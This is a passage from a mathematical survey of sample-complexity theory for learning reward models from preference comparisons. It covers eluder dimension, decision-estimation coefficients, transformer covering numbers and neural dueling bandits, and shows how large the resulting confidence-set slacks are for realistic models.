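Changing the activation function helps less than one might hope. A leaky ReLU outputs $z$ for positive $z$ and $az$ for negative $z$, with a small slope such as $a=0.1$. A single leaky unit is an increasing function of a linear score, with slopes between 0.1 and 1, so its eluder dimension is at most of order $100\,d$ up to a logarithm. But two leaky units make a ReLU:

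$$\mathrm{relu}(z)=\frac{\mathrm{leaky}(z)+a\,\mathrm{leaky}(-z)}{1-a^2}.$$

Adding the second unit makes the eluder dimension exponential. Dong and colleagues conjecture that it is also exponential for deeper networks with a wider range of activations.

### From rewards to preferences

Neither paper treats comparisons, but the argument extends to them. We can pair each vector $u$ in the collection with the zero vector, where every unit outputs 0 because $b$ is negative. If the reward function is zero, the judge prefers $u$ with probability $\sigma(0)=0.5$. If the reward function is the unit that belongs to $u$, the probability is $\sigma(0.01)=0.5025$, while all the other pairs stay at 0.5. The pairs therefore form an eluder sequence of the same length for the preference class, at any tolerance below 0.0025. In general, an eluder sequence for rewards at tolerance $\epsilon$ becomes one for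 preferences at any tolerance below $\sigma(\epsilon)-\tfrac12$. If the network scales every input to length 1, the zero vector isn't available, but any vector from the collection can replace it, which shortens the sequence by one.

The eluder dimension can also be very large when the difference in probability isn't tiny. With $R=100$, one can multiply the same units by 100. Each unit then gives its own vector a reward of 1, and the judge prefers that vector 73% of the time, so the preference class has an eluder dimension above $2\times10^{14}$ at a tolerance of 0.23.

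### Finite, but too large to help

The eluder dimension is at most the number of inputs. As Li and colleagues note, it is also at most the number of pairs of functions in the class, because each step of the sequence needs a new pair. A pair that had already differed by more than $\epsilon$ at an earlier input would fail the test of near agreement. Text and computer precision are both finite, so the eluder dimension of any actual reward model is finite. But both bounds are very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, and seven billion weights of 16 bits each have $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ settings.

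At a fixed tolerance, the dimension is finite even though the weights are real-valued. For $R=1$, moving the input by a distance $s$ changes the difference between two units by at most $2s$. Suppose an eluder sequence contained three inputs within $\epsilon/8$ of one another. Two functions that differ by more than $\epsilon$ at the last of them would differ by more than $3\epsilon/4$ at the other two, and the squared differences there would sum to more than $\epsilon^2$, which the definition of an eluder sequence rules out. A region of diameter $\epsilon/8$ therefore holds at most two inputs of the sequence. In 20 dimensions with $\epsilon=0.01$, the formula for covering a ball gives an upper bound on the eluder dimension of about $3\times10^{70}$.

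None of these limits rescues the standard regret bound, $\sqrt{d_E\log\mathcal{N}\,T}$, since no one will collect $10^{14}$ comparisons.

### Where the dimension is small

Frozen features with a linear head and a logistic link remain the standard favorable case. For linear functions, Li and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $d\log(R/\epsilon)$ that matches the upper bound. It is an open question whether an increasing link actually multiplies the eluder dimension by the squared ratio of its largest to smallest slope. For a ReLU, the smallest slope is zero, so the upper bound is infinite, and the packing argument shows that this is not an artifact of the proof.

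The same bound covers any class that becomes linear after a fixed transformation of the inputs. Polynomials are an example, since they are linear in their monomials. A general quadratic function has 231 monomials with 20 inputs and 8.4 million with 4,096 inputs.

Kernel classes extend this to infinitely many features. A kernel $K(x,x')$ is an inner product between feature vectors that the learner never has to write down, and the functions linear in those features form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Huang, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension*, relate the eluder dimension of a ball of radius $S$ in this space to the information gain

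$$\gamma(\lambda;x_1,\dots,x_n)=\log\det\left(I+\tfrac1\lambda K_n\right),$$

where $K_n$ is the matrix of kernel values between the inputs. The gain measures how much noisy observations at these inputs reveal about the function, and an input that resembles earlier ones adds little. Set $\lambda=(\epsilon/2S)^2$. As in the calculation for the plane, every independent input multiplies the determinant by more than 1.5, so it adds more than $\log 1.5$ to the gain. The eluder dimension is therefore smaller than the critical information gain, the smallest $k$ for which no $k$ inputs have a gain above $k\log1.5$. Conversely, any input that adds more than $\log2$ is independent, and this gives a lower bound that matches up to constants and a logarithm.

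Whether a kernel class is small enough depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall, which reflects how smooth its functions are. Suppose the $i$-th eigenvalue is at most of order $i^{-\beta}$ and the inputs have $d$ dimensions. The estimates that Huang and colleagues quote put the eluder dimension at scale $1/T$ at no more than about $T^{2(\beta+d)/(\beta(\beta-1))}$, and the log covering number at about $T^{2/(\beta-1)}$. For $d=20$ and $\beta=20$, the standard regret bound then grows as $T^{0.66}$. For $\beta=10$ it grows as $T^{0.94}$, and below about 9.3 it is vacuous. Such a guarantee needs very smooth rewards when the inputs have many dimensions. (Very wide networks whose weights barely move in training behave like a kernel class.)

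All these examples are linear functions in some form, but Li and colleagues use parities to show that a class can have a small eluder dimension without being a generalized linear model with few features. The inputs are strings of $d$ signs, and each function multiplies the signs at a chosen set of positions. With the signs written as bits, each function is linear in arithmetic modulo 2. Two parities that agree on some inputs also agree on every combination of them, so only a linearly independent input can reveal a new disagreement, and the eluder dimension is at most $d$. But writing the class as an increasing function of a linear score takes at least $2^{d/2}-1$ features. For $d=100$, the eluder dimension is at most 100, while the number of features is at least about $10^{15}$. Results stated in terms of the eluder dimension therefore cover more than generalized linear models with few features,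 though parities do not resemble a reward model for text.

The eluder dimension can also stay large when the reward has useful structure. Dong and colleagues show that it is still of order $d$ for linear rewards in which only $s$ of the $d$ weights are nonzero. The list of well-understood cases seems to have hardly changed by 2025, since *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) again cites linear and kernel classes. It also notes that guarantees based on the eluder dimension are sometimes too loose.

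### Is the measure at fault, or the problem?

An eluder dimension of $10^{14}$ makes one upper bound useless, but it doesn't prove that the problem is hard to learn. For example, for functions on $1,\dots,n$ that are 0 below some threshold and 1 from there on, the eluder dimension is $n$, but the largest input is always a best choice, so the learner has nothing to learn.

However, the problem is also hard for ReLU units. Dong and colleagues prove that finding the best input takes exponentially many trials even if every trial reveals the exact reward, though their exponent needs the same correction as before. In 20 dimensions, suppose the true reward is a unit with a peak of 1 that is nonzero only within 11.5 degrees of a random direction. Until a trial lands in that region, every observed reward is zero. Each trial tests at most $4.4\times10^{-15}$ of the possible directions, so the learner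 needs more than $10^{14}$ trials for an even chance of seeing a nonzero reward. A comparison tests two inputs, so using comparisons can at best halve this number. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) analyses a version in which each answer is $+1$ or $-1$ with the reward as its mean, which is closer to what a judge provides.

Replacing every reward function $f$ by $1-f$ leaves the eluder dimension unchanged, because it depends only on differences between functions. But the learning problem becomes easy, since the learner now has to avoid one bad region instead of finding one good one. Foster and Rakhlin give the example $1-\mathrm{relu}(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$, whose eluder dimension is exponential although some algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{poly}(d)\,T}$. (If the learner may choose any point of the unit ball, the zero vector always earns the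 top reward.) Any measure that treats $f$ and $1-f$ alike therefore cannot reflect the difficulty of both problems.

So far the true reward has been as awkward as the class allows. People's preferences are presumably kinder than that, and one could hope that an optimistic learner would then do well. Dong and colleagues show that it need not. Their class consists of two-layer networks on the unit sphere,

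$$f(x)=\tfrac1{64}\langle\theta_1,x\rangle+\alpha\,\mathrm{relu}\big(\langle\theta_2,x\rangle-\tfrac{31}{32}\big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

and the true reward has $\alpha=0$, so it is linear and never exceeds $1/64$. The learner can't know that $\alpha$ is zero. In any untested direction on the side of the sphere where the linear part isn't negative, a bonus of $1/32$ might still be waiting, so the optimistic value there is at least twice the best true reward. The learner keeps looking for the bonus. Each trial rules it out only within about 14 degrees, and in 20 dimensions it takes more than a trillion trials to clear that half of the sphere. If the learner had known that the reward was linear, 20 noiseless measurements would have been enough. The cost of optimism thus comes from what the network could represent, even if the truth is simple.

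One response is to restrict the network. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) studies networks on the unit sphere in which each hidden unit has a weight vector but no bias, so no single unit can isolate a small region. It makes further structural assumptions and cites the lower bounds of Dong and colleagues as evidence that some restriction is necessary, but reward models for language are not restricted in these ways.

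### Settling for a local maximum

Because a learner may be unable to find the best action, Dong and colleagues instead have it look for an approximate local maximum, a point where the slope is at most $\epsilon$ and the reward curves upward by no more than order $\sqrt\epsilon$ in any direction. They measure local regret against the worst such point.

The ViOlin algorithm does not use optimism. In each round it chooses the action with the highest average predicted reward under its current distribution over models. The training loss measures the model's error in predicting the reward at the latest two actions, and the slope and curvature of the reward at the earlier one along random directions. ViOlin measures the slope and curvature by taking differences between the rewards of very close actions. If the last action wasn't near a local maximum, an accurate model can be used to find a better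 one, so the next action raises the true reward by an amount of order $\epsilon^2$, minus the prediction error. Such improvements can't continue for long because rewards can't exceed 1.

The bound depends on the sequential Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random signs when each input may depend on the signs so far. For two-layer networks with bounded weights and smooth activations, this stays moderate, and the local regret is of order

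$$\frac{T^{3/4}}{\epsilon^2}$$

with only a polylogarithmic dependence on $d$. The bound becomes informative once $T$ exceeds about $\epsilon^{-8}$, which is $10^8$ trials for $\epsilon=0.1$. If the output weights are negative and the activation is convex and increasing, the reward is concave in the action. Every local maximum is then global, and the ordinary regret is of order $T^{7/8}$.

This guarantee is not useful for the reward with one narrow peak, because the flat region where the reward is zero counts as a local maximum. The learner can therefore satisfy the theorem without ever seeing a nonzero reward. The method also fits poorly with preference data, because it takes differences between exact numerical rewards and needs actions that it can change by tiny amounts, whereas a judge gives noisy one-bit answers about discrete text. Noise alone is enough to make the number of trials depend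 on $d$. Dong and colleagues construct a class of $d$ candidate linear rewards, whose log size is only $\log d$, for which any learner with Gaussian noise needs on the order of $d$ trials to find an approximate local maximum.

### Measures that take account of the best response

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, propose the dissimilarity dimension, which considers only responses that some candidate rates highly. It is the largest $m$ for which there are functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$ and inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ such that each $f_i(x_i)$ is at least a target value $\alpha$, while

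$$|f_j(x_i)-c|\le\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt m}\quad\text{for all } i<j$$

and some $c\le\alpha-\epsilon$. Each candidate likes its own input and finds all the earlier ones about equally mediocre.

Up to constants, the dissimilarity dimension $m$ never exceeds the eluder dimension. For linear rewards in $n$ dimensions it is at most $4n+3$, whatever the tolerance. Brukhim and colleagues also construct functions on a circle that are linear near their maximum and complicated elsewhere. Their dissimilarity dimension is at most 16, while their eluder dimension can be arbitrarily large. But the regret bound based on $m$ grows as $m^{1.25}$, while the earlier bound grows as the square root of the eluder dimension. Ignoring constants, the new bound is therefore better only if the eluder dimension exceeds $m^{2.5}$. For ReLU units the dissimilarity dimension is again exponential in $n$, of order $\epsilon^{-n/2}$,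 which is unavoidable because the problem itself is hard.

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* introduces a measure that weighs regret directly against information, the decision-estimation coefficient. For rewards with a current estimate $\hat f$, it has the form

$$\min_{p}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\max_{x'}f(x')-f(x)-\gamma\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

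The learner chooses a distribution $p$ over inputs, and an adversary then chooses the true reward. A loss counts for less if the same trial would reveal an error in the estimate. If the value of this game is at most $D/\gamma$ for every estimate, a suitable $\gamma$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{D\log\mathcal{N}\,T}$. Foster and Rakhlin show that, up to logarithmic factors, one can take $D$ to be the eluder dimension of the class of differences, so this bound is no worse than the older ones up to those factors.

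Using the decision-estimation coefficient can help a lot, because it distinguishes a narrow peak from a narrow dip. For Foster and Rakhlin's upside-down ReLU, it gives their polynomial regret bound. For the upright ReLU, *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) finds that a variant of the coefficient stays constant until the tolerance is exponentially small in $d$, and derives a lower bound of $2^{\Omega(d)}$. However, using the coefficient requires solving the min–max problem for the specific class, which for a reward model with billions of weights means an adversarial search over everything the network can represent.

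Coverability avoids that search because it measures the policies instead of the rewards. It is the smallest concentrability coefficient that any one data distribution could achieve against every policy the learner might play. For a single prompt,

$$C_{\rm cov}=\min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi}\ \max_y\ \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

In tasks with several steps, the ratio compares how often $\pi$ and $\mu$ reach each state and action. If the learner may choose any of $A$ responses, coverability equals $A$. Uniform data achieve this value, and no other distribution gives a smaller one, because some response always has probability at most $1/A$. If only one of a million responses is good, coverability is a million, which is no improvement on the eluder dimension.

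A KL penalty keeps every optimal policy within a factor $e^\eta$ of the reference policy $\pi_0$. Taking $\mu=\pi_0$ shows that coverability is at most $e^\eta$, regardless of the number of responses or the network that computes the reward. This limit is about 2.7 for $\eta=1$ and 22,000 for $\eta=10$. The bound then depends on the network only through the logarithm of its covering number.

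## Covering numbers of transformers and the size of their confidence sets

A likelihood confidence set for a transformer needs a slack of about the logarithm of the network's covering number. One can bound that logarithm using either the number of weights or their magnitude. Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, call these parameter-counting and norm-based bounds.

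### Counting the weights

Suppose the $p$ weights of a network form a vector of length at most $R$, and moving this vector by a distance $s$ changes the reward of any input by at most $\Lambda s$. The number $\Lambda$ is a Lipschitz constant. A cover of the weight vectors at distance $\epsilon/\Lambda$ then gives a cover of the reward functions at distance $\epsilon$, so the formula for covering a ball gives

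$$\log\mathcal{N}(\epsilon)\le p\,\log\left(1+\frac{2R\Lambda}{\epsilon}\right).$$

Depth can make $\Lambda$ very large, but only its logarithm matters. If each of 32 layers doubles the effect of a change, $\Lambda$ is multiplied by about four billion, while its natural logarithm increases by about 22.

The count is even simpler at finite precision. A network with $p$ weights of 16 bits each can represent at most $2^{16p}$ functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about $11.1\,p$.

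Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, refines the count for matrices of low rank, whose outputs vary in only a few directions. For $m\times d$ matrices of rank at most $r$, the log covering number is at most

$$r(d+m-r)\,\log\left(\frac{C B_x B_w}{\epsilon}\right),$$

where $B_x$ limits the length of the inputs, $B_w$ limits the spectral norm (the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector), and $C$ is a universal constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but one of rank 8 has only 65,472 degrees of freedom.

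### Measuring the weights

Norm-based bounds use an approximation argument due to Maurey. Take an $m\times d$ matrix whose entries have absolute values that sum to at most $B$. This matrix is a weighted average of very simple matrices, each with a single nonzero entry $\pm B$, and the zero matrix. Draw $q$ of the simple matrices at random according to their weights and average them. The result typically misses the original by at most $B/\sqrt q$, so at least one set of draws comes that close. There are at most $(2md+1)^q$ possible averages, and choosing $q=B^2B_x^2/\epsilon^2$ gives the bound that Trauger and Tewari prove for linear maps:

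$$\log\mathcal{N}(\epsilon)\le\frac{B_x^2B^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log(2md+1).$$

The number of entries has moved inside the logarithm, but the tolerance has moved outside. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $B=10$ and $B_x=1$, the two methods give these bounds on the log covering number:

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Counting | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 million | 170,000 |
| 0.01 | 130 million | 17 million |
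| 0.001 | 170 million | 1.7 billion |
| 1/200,000 | 260 million | 69 trillion |

Truong combines bounds of both kinds by taking the smaller one at each tolerance. FREEHAND uses a tolerance of about $1/N$. With 200,000 comparisons, that corresponds to the last row of the table, where the counting bound is much smaller.

A value of $B=10$ is also optimistic, because even the identity matrix of this size has entries that sum to 4,096. With $B=4096$, the norm-based bound is larger than the count at every tolerance up to 1.

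### Through one attention layer

For a token vector $x_\tau$, an attention layer computes a score $x_\tau^\top W_{QK}\,x_t$ for every token $x_t$ in the text. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer then averages the value vectors $W_V^\top x_t$ with these weights and applies an activation function.

To cover the layer, one replaces its matrices with nearby ones from a finite set and asks how far the output can move. Suppose all tokens have length at most 1, and the replacement for $W_{QK}$ gets every score right to within $s$. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, show that the softmax weights then change by at most $2s$ in total. The value vectors have length at most $B_V$, so their average moves by at most $2sB_V$. If the replacement for $W_V$ gets every value vector right to within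 $v$, the average moves by at most another $v$. An activation function with Lipschitz constant $L_\sigma$ makes the total at most

$$L_\sigma\,(2B_V s+v).$$

With $s=0.01$ and $B_V=L_\sigma=1$, score errors contribute at most 0.02, whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000. The length has no effect because the softmax bound depends on the largest error in any single score, not on the sum of the errors.

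The bound of Edelman and colleagues still contains the logarithm of the text length $T$, because they cover the linear maps only on a given list of inputs. This list must include every token of all $m$ training examples, which gives a factor $\log(mT)$. If the network also learns a separate vector for each position, the dependence on $T$ can become linear. In their experiments, the number of examples transformers needed to learn the logical AND of three hidden bits grew more slowly than the total number of bits. With 400 bits, one network overfitted 100 examples but learned the right rule from 200.

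Trauger and Tewari remove the dependence on sequence length by using a matrix cover that works for every input of bounded norm, so they don't need a list of training inputs. For 200,000 examples, the reduction looks modest, because going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 raises $\log(mT)$ only from 19 to 24. Their kind of cover also matters because FREEHAND needs brackets that hold for every response a policy might give, which a cover restricted to the training texts doesn't supply.

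### How the norms multiply with depth

In a deep network, an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones. If every token that enters an attention layer is off by at most $\delta$, the value vectors are off by at most $B_V\delta$. Each score depends on two tokens, so it is off by at most $2B_{QK}\delta$, and the softmax bound doubles this. The averaged output is therefore off by at most $B_V(1+4B_{QK})\delta$, where $B_V$ and $B_{QK}$ are spectral norms.

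In Trauger and Tewari's theorem for $L$ layers, the errors from layer $i$ grow by the product

$$\alpha_i=\prod_{j=i+1}^{L}L_\sigma B_C B_V(1+4B_{QK}),$$

where $B_C$ is the spectral norm of the matrix that follows the activation function. The log covering number grows with the square of this product. Edelman and colleagues remark that the exponential growth with depth can be avoided if the spectral norms and $L_\sigma$ are at most 1. But in the explicit product, each layer still contributes a factor of 5 when these numbers equal 1.

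For a transformer with 12 layers of width 768, three square matrices per layer, and every norm in the theorem equal to 1, $\alpha_1=5^{11}$, or about 49 million. At a tolerance of 0.01, the theorem's bound on the log covering number is above $10^{21}$. A bound based on counting the 21 million weights is about $6\times10^8$, even if every matrix gets a tolerance fine enough for the worst amplification.

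Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, avoid much of this growth by splitting each matrix according to its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. They use a counting argument to cover the low-rank part formed by the large singular values, and use the norm of the remainder to cover the rest. An index between 0 and 2 sets the balance between the two parts. The bound depends on the matrix's rank when the index is 0 and on the sum of its squared entries when the index is 2. One can choose the index after training, separately for each matrix.

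They compare the leading factors in the bounds on the gap between training loss and expected loss. In the table, $N$ is the width, the spectral norms are bounded, and $C$ stands for the amplification per layer:

| Bound | Norm of each matrix | Leading factor | Text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | sum of column lengths | $C^L L^{3/2}N$ | logarithmic |
| Trauger and Tewari | sum of absolute entries | $C^L L^{3/2}N^{3/2}$ | none |
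| Sakai and Imaizumi | singular values | $\sqrt L\,N$ | logarithmic |

The last factor is the square root of $LN^2$, and $LN^2$ is the number of weights up to a constant. When only the spectral norms are known, the best of these bounds therefore amounts to a parameter count.

Results on trained networks were similar. Sakai and Imaizumi evaluated their leading factor on the BERT Miniatures, a family of small pretrained language models, and the best index was 0 for every matrix in every model. Each head's attention matrices have rank at most 64 by design. The singular values of the feedforward matrices fall more slowly, but the extra dependence on depth and width from a positive index would have outweighed any reduction in the factor. The new factor grew more slowly with depth and width than that of Edelman and colleagues. Sakai and Imaizumi plot only this growth relative to the smallest models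 and expect the absolute bounds to be vacuous. Trauger and Tewari measured the sum of absolute weights in a one-layer network trained on 300 artificial examples and found that it didn't grow with input length.

In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to improve the rate instead of the dependence on norms. They claim that the excess loss falls as $1/n$ with $n$ examples, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ in the earlier work. Their general bound contains $\log\mathcal{N}(\epsilon)/n$ plus a multiple of $\epsilon$. For low-rank matrices, $\log\mathcal{N}(\epsilon)$ grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so the claimed rate holds up to a logarithmic factor, with the degrees of freedom in the numerator. But the norm-based theorem for deep networks appears to take one logarithm too many, because it uses the logarithm of an expression that is already the log covering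 number in Trauger and Tewari's theorem. Without the extra logarithm, the term is of order $1/(n\epsilon^2)$, and the best choice of $\epsilon$ gives a rate of only $n^{-1/3}$.

### What a given slack can rule out

A reward model that gives every response the same score assigns probability one half to each answer, so its log-likelihood on $N$ comparisons is $-N\ln 2$. No model can have a log-likelihood above 0. If the slack is $N\ln 2$ or more, the confidence set therefore contains the constant reward, and every reward that predicts the training answers better than a coin flip, whatever the judges answered.

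When the confidence set contains a constant reward, no policy can have a worst-case lead above zero, because every policy has a lead of zero over the reference distribution under that reward. FREEHAND may therefore return a policy that reproduces the reference distribution, regardless of the comparisons.

The threshold of $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats per comparison (a nat is one unit of natural log-likelihood) is lenient, because noisy answers keep even the best fit's average log-likelihood below 0. If the better response always has a reward one unit higher under the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward has an average log-likelihood of $-0.58$ per comparison. The slack must then be below 0.11 nats per comparison to separate the true reward from the constant reward.

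If we set the constants in FREEHAND's slack to 1 and ignore the small term for the confidence level, a reward model with nine billion 16-bit weights needs a slack of $9\times10^9\times11.1\approx10^{11}$ nats. With 200,000 comparisons, the threshold is 139,000 nats, so the slack is about 720,000 times too large. Each comparison supplies one bit, so the slack falls below the threshold only when there are more comparisons than bits in the weights, which here means more than 144 billion comparisons.

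For a linear head on 4,096 frozen features, with $BR=10$ and $\epsilon=1/N$, the formula $d\log(BR/\epsilon)$ of Zhan and colleagues gives 0.57 nats per comparison at $N=100{,}000$ and 0.07 at one million. The constant reward can drop out of the confidence set from about 80,000 comparisons, or about 575,000 with the noisy judge above. A useful policy requires more comparisons, because even at one million the square root in FREEHAND's theorem contributes a factor of 0.26. The bound multiplies this by the coverage coefficient and by $\kappa$, which is at least 4 for the logistic link.

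Low-rank adapters lie between these extremes. An adapter leaves a pretrained matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only weights that training changes. The fixed part doesn't affect the covering number, because it shifts every candidate by the same amount. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, almost the same as the degrees of freedom in Truong's formula. If 64 such matrices have adapters, there are 4.2 million trainable weights. With 200,000 comparisons, the cases compare as follows:

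| What training can change | Slack in nats | Slack per comparison | Comparisons needed to get below $\ln2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine billion weights | $10^{11}$ | 500,000 | 144 billion |
| Rank-8 adapters on 64 matrices | 47 million | 230 | 67 million |
| Rank-1 adapter on one matrix | 91,000 | 0.45 | 131,000 |
| Linear head on 4,096 features | 59,000 | 0.30 | 80,000 |

The first three rows count 16-bit weights, and the last uses the formula for linear rewards. At this sample size, even a rank-2 adapter on a single matrix is too large.

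Norm-based bounds don't rescue the larger classes. A bound of the form $A/\epsilon^2$ at $\epsilon=1/N$ grows as $N^2$, so one has to use wider brackets. By the argument for FREEHAND's slack, brackets of width $\epsilon$ add at most $N\epsilon$ to it. The total is then

$$N\epsilon+\frac{4A}{\epsilon^2},$$

where the factor 4 comes from turning a cover of rewards into brackets. The best width makes this $3A^{1/3}N^{2/3}$, which falls below $N\ln 2$ once $N$ exceeds about $81A$. For the 12-layer network with norms of 1, that means $10^{19}$ comparisons.

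### When the policy is the reward model

Many developers don't train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, for example, fits the policy itself to the comparisons. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which one can solve for the reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for

$$r_\pi(x,y)=\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\frac1\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

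where $y_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Every class of policies thus induces a class of rewards.

These rewards add up over tokens. Suppose a policy makes each token of one 500-token response 10% more likely than the reference does, and each token of another 10% less likely. With $\eta=10$, the first response's reward is about 10 higher, so $\kappa$ is at least about 23,000. For 1,000-token responses, the difference is about 20 and $\kappa$ exceeds 500 million. $\kappa$ has no upper limit, because a policy can make a token's probability arbitrarily close to zero. FREEHAND's guarantee therefore applies only if one restricts the policies so that the log ratios stay bounded.

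The covering number also depends on the length of the response. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. If two policies' scores differ by at most $s$, the log probability of each chosen token differs by at most $2s$, and the induced rewards by at most $2sT/\eta$. For $T=500$ and $\eta=10$, this is $100s$, so the cover of the scores has to be 100 times finer than the cover of the rewards. This adds $\log100\approx4.6$ per weight to a bound based on parameter count, but it multiplies a norm-based bound by 10,000, a factor that grows as $T^2$. Trauger and Tewari's bound is independent of length for a network that produces one number from the whole text, but this independence doesn't carry over to a sum over response tokens.

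With 16-bit weights, there are still at most $2^{16p}$ policies, so nine billion weights again give a slack of $10^{11}$ nats. The constant reward now corresponds to the reference policy, for which every log ratio is zero. With 200,000 comparisons, the confidence set therefore can't rule out that the model was already optimal before preference training.

### Why a tighter count isn't enough

These slacks would plausibly be large even with the tightest covering bounds. Suppose a reward class can memorize any pattern of answers to the $N$ training comparisons, giving each answer a probability near 1. There are $2^N$ patterns, and the functions that memorize two different patterns give very different probabilities on at least one comparison. No member of a fine cover can be close to both functions, so the log covering number is at least $N\ln2$. Large networks can plausibly memorize this way.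 Truong cites a proof that even one attention layer with low-rank weights has a substantial capacity to memorize.

Such a class also needs a large slack. With the noisy judge from before, the true reward has an average log-likelihood of $-0.58$, while a reward that has memorized the judge's answers, including the noise, gets nearly 0. A confidence set centred on the best fit therefore excludes the true reward unless its slack is at least about $0.58N$. With that much slack, the set also contains every reward that memorizes the answers, whatever it predicts for new responses.

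Local complexity measures yield the $1/n$ rates by counting only the functions close to the best one. For linear rewards, the analysis of Zhu and colleagues removes the logarithmic factor but still depends on the number of features. Removing that factor for a model with nine billion weights would still leave nine billion nats, or 45,000 per comparison.

A larger saving would require proof that the rewards vary in far fewer directions than there are weights. If they varied in only 1,000 directions, with $BR=10$ as before, the slack at 200,000 comparisons would be 0.07 nats per comparison. Sakai and Imaizumi note that their bounds don't use low-dimensional structure in the network's activations, or anything about the path training takes.

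Bounds that adapt to the trained weights can limit the expected loss of the trained network, as can PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how far training moves from a prior distribution over weights. But a confidence set must also contain the true reward, whose weights are unknown. To justify a smaller slack, one must therefore assume that the true reward belongs to a smaller class, such as the networks with low rank or small norms. Edelman and colleagues give some support for this assumption when the reward depends on only $s$ of the input bits. They construct transformers for such functions whose attention norms grow at most linearly in $s$, up to logarithmic factors. For a general function of those bits, however, the feedforward norms in their construction grow as $2^s$.

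## Neural tangent kernel analyses of dueling bandits

Bounds that grow with the number of weights make the confidence set of a large reward model too wide to be useful. Neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory describes networks with layers so wide that training barely changes the weights, which keeps them close to linear models with fixed features. For such networks, regret depends on the number of directions in feature space that the comparisons cover, which can be far smaller than the number of weights.

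### From a wide network to a linear model

Let $h(x;\theta)$ be the reward that a network with weights $\theta$ predicts for an input $x$, such as a prompt with a response. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights and $g(x)$ the gradient of $h(x;\theta)$ at $\theta_0$, which lists how fast the prediction changes with each weight. As long as the weights stay near $\theta_0$,

$$h(x;\theta)\approx h(x;\theta_0)+\langle g(x),\theta-\theta_0\rangle.$$

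The right-hand side is linear in the weights, with $g(x)$ as the feature vector. If every hidden layer has $m$ units, the NTK is $K(x,x')=\langle g(x),g(x')\rangle/m$. A small gradient step on $x'$ changes the prediction at $x$ in proportion to $K(x,x')$.

The linear approximation is more accurate in wider networks because each weight has to move less. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of $m$ units and predicts the reward by adding up their outputs and dividing by $\sqrt m$. To raise the predicted reward by 1, each unit only has to contribute $1/m$, so its weights only have to move by about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.001 for a million. The approximation error grows with the square of these movements, and over all units it adds up to the order of $1/\sqrt m$. In an infinitely wide network, the gradients don't change during training.

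### Counting the directions in use

Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, point out that a regret bound in terms of the number of weights $p$ would be vacuous for a wide network, which has many more weights than the learner has rounds. They replace $p$ with the effective dimension, which equals, up to logarithmic factors, the information gain of the observed inputs under the NTK.

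Their learner observes numerical rewards. In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) adapt the method to dueling bandits, in which the learner picks two options per round and sees only which one the judge prefers. Each pair of responses has a feature difference $z=(g(x)-g(x'))/\sqrt m$. With $\alpha$ for the smallest slope of the link and $\lambda$ for the strength of a penalty on moving the weights, the effective dimension is

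$$\tilde d=\log\det\Big(I+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\sum z z^\top\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all rounds and, within each round, all pairs that the learner could have compared.

Suppose $\alpha/\lambda=\tfrac12$ and there are two pairs whose feature differences have length 1 and inner product $c$. Their kernel matrix has ones on the diagonal and $c$ elsewhere, so

$$\tilde d=\log\det\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5c\\0.5c&1.5\end{pmatrix}=\log\big(2.25-0.25\,c^2\big).$$

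The effective dimension of two pairs is 0.81 when they are unrelated ($c=0$), 0.72 when $c=0.9$, and 0.69 when they are identical. The difference is much larger with a thousand pairs, where the effective dimension is $\log 501\approx6.2$ if they are all identical and $1000\log1.5\approx405$ if they are unrelated.

### How the algorithms choose a pair

In each round, a prompt arrives with $K$ responses. The learner first trains the network on all past comparisons by minimizing

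$$-\frac1m\sum_{i<t}\log\sigma\big(h(x_{w,i};\theta)-h(x_{l,i};\theta)\big)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

which is the usual reward-model loss plus the penalty on moving the weights. A special initialization makes every predicted reward zero at $\theta_0$, so each past comparison initially costs $\log2$. Training can only lower the total, and the penalty is part of that total, so the weight vector moves by at most $\sqrt{2t\log2/(m\lambda)}$ in $t$ rounds. With $\lambda=1$ and a million units per layer, that is 0.037 after 1,000 rounds.

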